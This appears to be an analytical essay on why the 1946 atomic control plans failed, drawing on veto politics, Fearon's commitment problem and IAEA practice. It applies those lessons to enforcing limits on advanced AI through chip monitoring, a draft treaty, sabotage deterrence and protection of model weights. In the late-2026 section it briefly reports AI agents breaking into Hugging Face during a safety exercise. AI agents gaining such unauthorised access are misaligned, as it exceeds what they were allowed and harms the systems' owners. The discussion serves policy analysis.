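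Reluctance to give up control of its own troops explains why the United States wanted a veto in 1945, even though a friendly majority made one seem unnecessary. It also explains why Baruch's speech asked other governments to accept punishment by majority vote but offered no troops to inflict it, and why Ridgway's memorandum favored keeping the American contingent small. The reluctance was still present in 1994, when President Clinton's directive on peacekeeping stated that the president would never give up command of American forces, although he might put them under a foreign commander's operational control.

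The Article 43 talks broke down in 1947 over whether contributions should be equal, not over reluctance to lend troops. The United States proposed the largest force of any power, and could do so safely because its veto protected it from unwanted orders.

### The commitment problem

Even if both governments had honestly wanted an agreement and had known each other's aims, they could still have failed to reach one if it was going to change which of them was stronger. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and James Fearon gave the standard account of it in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He began with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

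Fearon then asked what happens when one side is growing stronger. The following figures are illustrative. Two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as influence over a region. Each values a share received next year at 90 per cent of the same share received now, so the whole stake is worth 10 over time. If they go to war, the winner takes everything permanently and each side loses 2 by fighting. State A, which is growing stronger, has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war this year and a 50 per cent chance from next year on.

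If state B attacks now, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning stakes worth 10 but loses 2 by fighting, so it can expect 6. A's 20 per cent chance is worth 2, but it would also lose 2 by fighting, so it can expect nothing. A permanent split that gave B 0.7 a year and A 0.3 would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A, so both would prefer it to war.

Next year, B can expect only 3 from a war. A can then demand 0.7 a year for itself, and B will accept the remaining 0.3, which is worth exactly 3. B knows this in advance. Even if A gave it everything this year, B would end up with 1 plus 90 per cent of 3, or 3.7, so it does better by attacking now. B attacks because A cannot commit itself to restraint next year, even though neither state has misunderstood the other or wants a war for its own sake.

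In Fearon's notation, B attacks if δp₂ − p₁ > C(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, C is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight on the following year. In the example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.02. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of commitment problem to the same source, a large and rapid shift in power.

Fearon's reasoning about war also applies to 1946, when the alternative was an arms race, because both atomic plans would have shifted power first and relied on promises afterwards. Once the Soviet Union had revealed its plants, the Americans could have demanded more before disarming, and their planners would still have known where the plants were. The Soviet Union would have had the larger army and less reason to admit inspectors after the United States destroyed its bombs.

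An international force could have enforced atomic control, but states would have had to build it from their own troops and money over several years, and keep supplying it once it was strong enough to threaten them. They needed to trust one another's promises before they could create the force meant to make such promises trustworthy.

Fearon mentions a way out, in which the rising state transfers some of the sources of its new strength to the other side. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century diplomats did this when they allowed one power territory to compensate for another's gains. Lilienthal's board planned to spread atomic plants among the powers, which would have worked in much the same way. Small steps can also help, because if each exchange barely changes the balance, neither side gains much by stopping. But the atomic balance was hard to divide into small steps. A tenth of the American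 stockpile in 1947 was roughly one bomb, and a survey of a single region could have exposed the only large plutonium works the Soviet Union was building.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro qualified Fearon's argument. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, they showed that rivals who can fully observe a state's military investments can deter them, so the shift in power never happens. The danger comes from secret or ambiguous programs. Perfect inspection would therefore have solved much of the American problem in 1946. But it would also have let the United States threaten Stalin's program before it produced a bomb, which gave him another reason to keep inspectors out.

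The commitment problem can arise even when every government acts in good faith, and it fits more of the record than the other explanations. In 1947 the Soviet Union and the United States each worried about what would happen to troops once they were abroad. In 1962 each wanted to be able to stop disarmament between stages. But this explanation holds only if both governments preferred some possible agreement to an arms race. If Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did, no guarantee would have helped, and his wish for a bomb would be enough to explain the Soviet refusal.

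### Weighing the force: an example

A simple inequality can show how several of these explanations work together. Suppose a state accepts an international force only if v × e × L is greater than c × H. Here v is the chance that a rival violates the treaty, e is the share of violations that the force prevents, and L is the loss from a violation. The chance that someone uses the force against the state itself is c, and H is the harm this would do.

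The figures below are illustrative and cover the first ten years of a treaty without a veto. A loss of 100 stands for living next to a rival that has secretly become the only atomic power, and a loss of 200 for a war with the other members.

| | United States, 1946 | Soviet Union, 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v, chance that the rival violates | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| e, share of violations prevented | 0.1 | 0.1 |
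| L, loss from a violation | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected gain, v × e × L** | **5** | **4** |
| c, chance that the force is used against the state | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| H, harm if it is used | 200 | 200 |
| **Expected harm, c × H** | **4** | **30** |
| Result | Accepts, narrowly | Refuses |

The value of e is low because, as Acheson pointed out, a force could rarely stop a great power. The values of c differ because the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could expect friends on the Council to protect it with their votes. In the table, the two governments distrust each other about equally but reach opposite answers.

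A small rise in c, from 0.02 to 0.03, would increase the expected harm to 6 and lead the United States to refuse as well. The commitment problem affected the United States too, because an American official in 1946 had to guess how the Council would vote in the 1950s, after the country would have given up its bombs.

Making the force stronger would not easily persuade the Soviet Union to accept it. With the other figures unchanged, e, the share of American violations the force could stop, would have to exceed 0.75. But a force that strong would have to be able to defeat the United States, and as Schelling's analysis implied, it could then defeat the Soviet Union as well. H would therefore rise with e, and if the two rose in proportion, the Soviet Union would still refuse, however strong the force became.

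If the two powers keep the veto, neither can be a target, so c is zero for both. But the force prevents none of the violations they commit, so e is zero too. It can still act against small states. If there is a 0.3 chance that a small state commits a violation, the force stops 80 per cent of such violations, and each one causes a loss of 20, then the expected gain is 4.8 and the expected harm is zero, so both powers accept.

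The formula leaves out the cost of the force and the loss of a state's own bombs. It also fails to predict that the United States and the Soviet Union would be unable to agree on an Article 43 force in 1947, even though each had a veto over its use. Gromyko thought such a force could endanger the Soviet Union without attacking it, for example by giving the United States bases in nearby states.

### Whether other terms could have worked

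Historians disagree about whether a better or earlier offer would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and doubt that clearer or better-informed policymaking would have changed the result. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko reach a similar conclusion in their book on the bomb and the early Cold War. *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), a review of the book in Times Higher Education, summarises their case. After the news of Soviet atomic spying, trusting the Soviet Union with a shared bomb would have been political suicide for Truman. Henry Stimson, the wartime US Secretary of War, had seriously considered an agreement, but he had no counterpart in Moscow. Above all, neither state could accept even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat.

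By contrast, the historian James Chace thought that Stimson and Acheson had found a workable approach in the autumn of 1945. Stimson wanted to take the matter directly to the Soviet Union before it became a public contest at the United Nations. In an essay reprinted in part in Omnilogy's *Sharing the Atom Bomb* (2020), Chace claims that the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement that checked the spread of nuclear weapons.

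Joseph Lieberman, who wrote a history of these negotiations and later became a US senator, suggested a different bargain, in which the United States would have recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence and Stalin might then have felt safe enough to admit inspectors. Wu remarks that nobody can prove or disprove this. But Stalin's army already controlled most of the region, so he seems to have had little reason to make so large a concession for recognition. The bargain would also have harmed the countries of Eastern Europe.

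The optimists are right that the Americans hardly tested what the Soviet Union would accept. Wu finds that from the autumn of 1945 they tried to design a control system that would work and gave little thought to whether it would be acceptable. Even so, the evidence about Stalin favours the pessimists. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians find little sign that he feared an arms race, and he opposed foreign missions in his country. One historian they cite speculates that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945, but that would have been a much bigger change than a better American proposal.

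The causes of the refusal were closely connected, so "overdetermined" may be slightly misleading, because it suggests independent causes, any one of which could have been removed without changing the outcome. The Soviet Union feared hostile votes, foreign inspectors and broken promises largely because it was the rival of the United States, and a friendlier relationship would have eased all three fears. Most of the alternative histories that Zaidi and Dafoe consider would have changed that relationship or the balance of power rather than the wording of a treaty.

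The 1 per cent argument also depends on what the treaty requires. Hiding twenty bombs gives a government a huge advantage if every other state has given up its own, but hardly matters if that government and its rival have thousands each. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed treaties limiting their missiles even though neither could be certain of catching every violation.

Historians disagree partly because they have different kinds of agreement in mind. Stimson's approach did not include an international force. A pause in making bombs or an exchange of scientific information might have been possible in 1945, but there is very little evidence that the American or Soviet government would have accepted a force able to defeat it, on any terms. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power might have made a bargain easier. By 1962 the two countries were closer to equality than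 in 1946, though the United States was still well ahead in nuclear weapons. They agreed on a test ban the next year and dropped the force.

### Coercion for other countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest thing to the control body proposed in 1946 that states have accepted. Its inspectors report violations through the Director General to a Board of Governors, where no state has a veto. The Board can find that a country has broken its commitments, but it must leave punishment to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto, roughly as the Soviet Union proposed in December 1946.

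Inspectors' duties differ by country. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The treaty exempts five nuclear powers, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, although each has voluntarily opened some civilian plants to inspection.

A finding by the Board does not guarantee that the Council will act. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in 1993, but the Council did not impose sanctions over North Korea's nuclear weapons program until 2006, after the country had tested missiles and then a bomb. In 2011 the Board reported Syria for secretly building a reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia and China had voted against the report, and the Council did nothing.

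Iraq after 1991 is the nearest the United Nations has come to the punishment that Baruch wanted. After a coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material it could use in a nuclear weapon, and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. The inspectors found equipment for separating uranium by a method used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War, and supervised its destruction. By early 1994 the Agency had removed the last bomb-grade material from the country.

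This success depended on unusual circumstances. The United States alone had sent about half a million troops to the Gulf, and they had beaten the Iraqi army before the inspectors arrived. No permanent member of the Security Council was prepared to protect Iraq. The coalition's troops also remained under national command, because the Council had authorised governments to use force without taking control of it, much as in Korea.

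Agreement among the permanent members didn't last. By the late 1990s Russia, China and France wanted to relax the pressure on Iraq. The inspectors left in December 1998, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them. The inspectors returned in November 2002, but in March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded without a new authorisation from the Council. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991. The inspectors had therefore helped to disarm a defeated state, but they could not convince the United States, the strongest permanent member, that they had succeeded.

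The great powers would not accept an armed force that others could use against them, but they have allowed the Security Council to impose sanctions, inspections and even war on other countries. Smaller states have had to accept this. Evatt led an attempt to narrow the veto at San Francisco in 1945, but the great powers defeated it.

The permanent members of the Security Council also refused the more modest forces described in Article 43 of the UN Charter, although each member could have vetoed the forces' use. They have preferred to decide in each crisis whether to act, with troops under their own command, because a permanent arrangement might give a rival bases, influence or a claim on their soldiers.

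States have accepted inspection more readily than force. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, including a permanent member of the Security Council. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, so no single state can veto it. Punishment for a serious violation is still a matter for the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. In the first 25 years after the convention took effect, no member asked for such an inspection.

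## What the record suggests about enforcing limits on advanced AI

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have designed ways to stop any company or state from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task. They fear that nobody could control such a system, or that whoever did could dominate everyone else. Like the planners of 1946, they must plan every part of enforcement, from monitoring the dangerous work to acting against a violator.

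Most proposals for enforcing limits on advanced AI start with chips. A developer trains a large AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips. These operations gradually adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. The chips are expensive and very few companies can make them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares the chips' strategic importance with that of uranium in the nuclear age.

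### A draft treaty with two vetoes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, article by article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. They admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty.

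The draft bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in 2025. Every state would have 120 days to move its large groups of chips to declared sites that inspectors can visit. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Someone running 16 H100s at full speed in a private office would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

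Because owners would keep their chips, the draft's arrangement is closer to Gromyko's 1947 proposal to inspect national plants than to Lilienthal's Authority, though inspectors would have continuous access instead of making periodic visits. It shares the best idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which is that a violation can be established without proving intent. The draft defines unauthorised work beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

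Controlling chips is not enough, because better methods let developers reach the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year. They would therefore also restrict research, and check on researchers through interviews, whistleblowers and resident auditors. They estimate that the leading AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff.

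An Executive Council would govern the treaty, beginning with two members, the United States and China, and could approve a measure only if both agreed. The article on voting makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so if China suspected a secret data centre in Nevada, the United States could block the inspection and later the finding of a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter because it gives no single state that power over inspections. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the veto by letting each of the two powers run its own verification, with full access to what the treaty's technical staff learn.

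Each power would also have a good deal of say over the other's lawful work. A training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site, so a Chinese inspector could hold up a run in Texas by refusing to sign. But the inspector could not stop the company from going ahead with its government's support.

The draft leaves force to individual states. Any party with credible evidence of a serious violation may take "Protective Actions", from cyber-sabotage to seizing chips or bombing a data centre. Unless time is short, that party should first try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is proportionate, and the Executive Council reviews it afterwards. The draft cites Article 51 of the UN Charter as the legal basis and claims that self-defence against superintelligence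 may have to be pre-emptive. The American delegation made a similar proposal in July 1946, to count some preparations for atomic war as an armed attack.

The modern clause has the same weakness. If the United States bombed a Chinese data centre on evidence that China disputed, the Council could neither approve nor condemn the attack, because each member could block the decision. China would say the attack was disproportionate and that its promise not to retaliate did not apply. Scher and colleagues cite as military precedents the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear plants in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons.

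A state could leave the treaty on a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it would remain open to attack after leaving. Other states could probably enforce these terms on a small country, but Acheson would have dismissed the idea of enforcing them on the United States.

Scher and colleagues mention one way the treaty could be enforced against a great power without an attack. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. This would work only if nobody found a way to bypass the switches, and each government would be giving its main rival the means to cripple part of its economy. Scher and colleagues left the switches out of the draft treaty.

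### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage, rather than a treaty, to restrain the great powers. They argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Each state's intelligence services would watch the others, and each government would judge the evidence and act for itself. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear beforehand how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow outsiders some view into them.

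This is close to Acheson's opinion that governments would act or not act whatever a treaty said. The record gives less reason to expect that they will act. The United States left the Soviet program alone while it had the only atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that it seriously considered crippling the Chinese program in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A cyberattack costs far less than a war, so governments might be readier to use one. But a corrupted training run can look like an ordinary fault, and a government that does not recognise it as punishment has no reason to stop.

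The threat also needs a trigger, and Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no neat technical answer. Unlike a national separation plant under the 1946 scheme, a data centre is not a violation in itself, and it looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

*AI 2040*, by the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, combines a treaty with the threat of sabotage. It presents its recommendation as a story in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and states deliberately enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". According to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary of the plan, companies would pause work on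 new models but keep running the old ones, most countries would join a consortium by 2030, and third countries would receive a share of the world's computing power.

The scheme has the same drawback as the 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among the powers, because it gives more countries the means to break the agreement.

Some campaigners call for a "Baruch Plan for AI", an international authority with real power over the most dangerous development. Others want a ban but would leave its enforcement to states. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, by Miotti, proposes that the United States and its allies "prevent and deter" superintelligence anywhere in the world, beginning with bilateral agreements. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI campaigns for a ban, reports that a British member of parliament introduced a bill in September 2026 to prohibit superintelligence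 at home and require the government to seek an international ban. Baruch demanded that no state be able to veto the punishment of violators, and a ban that each government enforces against others does not meet that demand.

### What governments had agreed by late November 2026

Official practice is far behind these designs. At a summit in late September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to create a channel for warnings about AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes an incident of the kind the channel might cover. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to computers in the other country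 was a likely reason for a warning. But each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, and then the two would have to agree how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of the dialogue that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). In the Chinese account, which is more general, Xi says that AI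 must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

This is a statement of principle, and outsiders would find it very hard to check because a missile looks the same whether or not a person has to approve its target. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough.

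In the United States, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company controls its own models, an internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of the company's board makes sure that problems get fixed. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

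The same government has used compulsion when it wanted to. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, reports that the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic, which then had to disable both. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments of advanced American chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The change is meant to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres abroad.

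| | What somebody monitors | Who finds a violation | Who decides | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | Chips, training runs and research | Technical staff, and both powers separately | The United States and China, by consensus | Any state in the treaty |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivals' AI projects | Each state's intelligence services | Each state | Each state, by sabotage |
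| AI Futures Project | All AI research, which is public | Any government | States in the deal | States that can destroy each other's chips |
| US-China dialogue | Serious incidents | Each government | Each government | Each government |
| White House accord | The signatories' models | Company staff and a hired auditor | A committee of the board | The company |

None of these gives an international body power to compel a state. The draft treaty comes closest because its council may order a member to give up chips, but the council has no forces, and neither founding member has to accept an order against itself. The official steps do not create an international body. World leaders called for restraint at the United Nations in September. Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls in *Statement* but wrote that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

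### A seized computing cluster

The consultants of 1946 hoped for a year's warning after a seizure, and a similar estimate is possible for AI. Suppose a government seizes a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips and begins a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the limit in the draft treaty. An H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so about 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴, is more realistic.

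Together the chips perform 10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The run therefore takes 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

That is nearly 21 weeks. On the assumptions used earlier for Baruch's plan, enforcers needed 16 weeks against a small state without a protector and 58 against a great power. They would reach the small state with almost five weeks to spare, but the great power far too late. They might do better, because a data centre is easier to stop than to occupy. One of this size needs roughly 150 megawatts of electricity, and destroying its substation would halt it for weeks.

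The 145 days is also sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 145 days |
| Better methods cut the operations needed to a third | 48 days |
| The government seizes the cluster when a run is already 80 per cent complete | 29 days |
| The cluster has a million chips | 14 days |
| The run only has to pass the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations | 7 hours |

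Nobody knows how many operations would produce a dangerous system, so 5 × 10²⁶ is only an illustration. The treaty's own limit is low enough to work like the proposed ban on national uranium mines. But getting from a mine to a weapon took years, while a large cluster could go from the legal limit to the end of the run in five months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might have lengthened the warning time to a decade or more, but decided to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

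### A model that somebody has already trained

Training takes months, but a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy a model with a trillion weights in about 13 minutes. Stored at one byte each, those weights fill 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so the copy could run on a set of chips just small enough to escape monitoring under the draft treaty.

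A thief with 16 chips could serve only a few users at a time, and running thousands of copies would take a large cluster that inspectors might notice. But inspectors would have almost no warning of an attack that needs only one copy, such as breaking into a power company's network, or if a government seized a data centre where a dangerous model was already running.

Keeping stocks small, the 1946 safeguard for bomb material, would not help with AI models, because a model does not come in small quantities. The owner of a stolen model may also not notice the theft, because they still have the model. Soldiers who recovered a stolen piece of plutonium could weigh it to confirm they had all of it, but nobody could be sure they had found every copy of a model.

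Scher and colleagues conclude that states must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be much more intrusive. Their proposal would also limit further training of older models to 10²³ operations, which the seized cluster could complete in about 42 minutes. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prioritise protecting weights. Both recommendations seem right, but stopping early assumes that someone will recognise the danger in time, and protecting weights assumes that guards and software will hold out against the world's best intelligence services.

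### What Zaidi and Dafoe took from the Baruch Plan

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their 2021 study of atomic control with AI in mind and list nine lessons. Radical proposals can become official policy when people are frightened enough. Their supporters will have very different motives, and may need to include realists who care mainly about national power. Secrecy and security will dominate the discussion. Public opinion will matter a great deal. Scientists and engineers can shape policy, although their opponents will call them naive. Governments will muddle through with poor information and domestic politics to consider. A workable agreement will be hard to reach, and attempting one carries strategic, political and technological risks.

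The lesson about motives already applies to the politics of AI. Miotti notes that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence. They would probably want different treaties.

Zaidi and Dafoe also list how AI differs from atomic energy in the 1940s. The right-hand column below shows what each difference means for enforcement.

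| Difference | Likely effect on enforcement |
| --- | --- |
| Private companies develop AI, while states ran the early atomic programs | A government must control its own firms before it can keep a promise to others |
| AI is more widely spread, with lower barriers to entry | More possible violators, including small ones |
| AI is already valuable throughout the economy | Limits and sanctions cost more |
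| Outsiders can verify nuclear work more easily, with less disruption | Inspectors must see more and will still miss more |
| The science is more public | Secrecy protects less, but a ban on knowledge is harder |
| The dangers are subtler, and nothing like Hiroshima has shown them | Governments will act later |
| Accidents are harder to prevent, because AI systems are complex and adaptive | A state can do harm without meaning to break any rule |
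| AI's strategic value has no obvious ceiling | Even a small amount of cheating may pay |

Private development may help enforcement more than the table suggests. If its government wants it to stop, an AI company is more like Acheson's opium smugglers than like a state. Anthropic disabled two models when Washington used export controls against it, and no troops were needed. Enforcement becomes difficult again if the government is behind the project.

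The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI could be that the advantage from better AI has no ceiling. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate gains little from a few more, which made the later missile treaties easier to accept. If a slightly better AI system always gives a further advantage, governments will demand verification so strict that inspectors may be unable to provide it.

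The postwar case matches AI more closely now than it did in 2021, because two of the differences Zaidi and Dafoe listed that year have narrowed. They wrote that AI was broadly public and that relations between today's great powers were less hostile than those of the 1940s. The leading American companies now keep the weights of their best models secret, and the United States and China are in a dispute over chips.

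### How much one case can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the atomic negotiations are a single case. One large shock might have changed the outcome, so their failure alone is weak evidence about what must happen to other technologies.

The three postwar refusals would be fairly strong evidence that great powers almost never accept coercion by others, if the refusals were independent. Suppose that under this hypothesis they refuse 95 per cent of the time, and that under the alternative they decide according to the terms and refuse half the time. Someone who starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should, after one refusal, give the first a probability of 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.5), or about 66 per cent. After three independent refusals, the probability is 0.95³ ÷ (0.95³ + 0.5³), or about 87 per cent.

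The refusals were not independent, since the same two rivals made most of the decisions and each failure affected the next. On these assumptions, the right figure therefore lies between 66 and 87 per cent, which is high enough to plan on but far from certain.

Zaidi and Dafoe sensibly recommend studying how people reasoned during the episode instead of relying on how it ended. The record is more useful when read this way. Gromyko's fear of foreign bases and Ridgway's fear of losing control of American troops would make sense to their successors. Later cases involving other countries and weapons, such as the chemical weapons treaty, support the same conclusion.

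The strongest reason to doubt the comparison is that a state may have cause to fear its own AI. In 1946 each government feared the other's bomb and was happy enough with its own, but Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the state that built it. A government that believed this would have much less reason to cheat, and inspections of its own laboratories would protect it from its own companies. Under the acceptance condition set out earlier, it would expect a larger gain and have less cause to provoke an attack on itself. But there is little sign that the American or Chinese government sees AI this way. VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, and that both countries regard AI as a strategic advantage.

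### Three predictions

The predictions below cover roughly the next ten years. They assume that the United States and China remain rivals, stay ahead of everyone else in AI, and continue to value it mainly as a source of strength.

The two powers will accept inspection before they accept coercion. The Soviet Union treated the two separately in 1946, and the International Atomic Energy Agency and the chemical weapons treaty still do. As of 2026, the two powers had agreed only to exchange warnings and testing methods, so even inspection may be a long way off. It will come sooner if engineers find a way to check what chips are doing without exposing the models on them. The prediction would be wrong if either power accepted a penalty it could not block, or let its rival install shutdown switches, before it admitted foreign inspectors. Mutual sabotage without any inspection would also count against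 the prediction.

If states use force, they will use it against weaker countries. This requires the United States and China to agree that a third country's project is dangerous, or at least not to protect it. Iraq after 1991 is the model, and Scher and colleagues aim their measures against the spread of AI chips mainly at states outside the treaty. The November chip rule is less clear evidence, because its licences apply to Singapore and Brazil but its real target is China, so great powers evidently do put economic pressure on each other. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be as hard a case as Czechoslovakia in 1948, because it is a weak state that matters so much to two strong ones. This prediction would be wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues right, if the United States or China openly destroyed a data centre in the other's territory and the victim did not retaliate.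 The prediction would also look doubtful if both powers wanted to stop a small state's project and still failed to act.

Talks on a real halt will stall over who stops first, because one side is ahead and each doubts it could catch the other cheating. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thinks the United States has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. American negotiators will want inspectors in China before they give up that lead, and Chinese negotiators will ask why they should open their data centres while the Americans are still training.

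This lesson is the least certain of the three, because stopping is easier in AI than it was with atomic bombs. Two governments could switch off their largest computing clusters at the same time, and if one cheated, the other could restart. The United States could not have rebuilt a destroyed stockpile nearly as fast. A treaty under which both countries halted large training runs on the same date, or an American halt that China matched without first demanding concessions, would be good evidence that the quarrel of 1946 need not be repeated.
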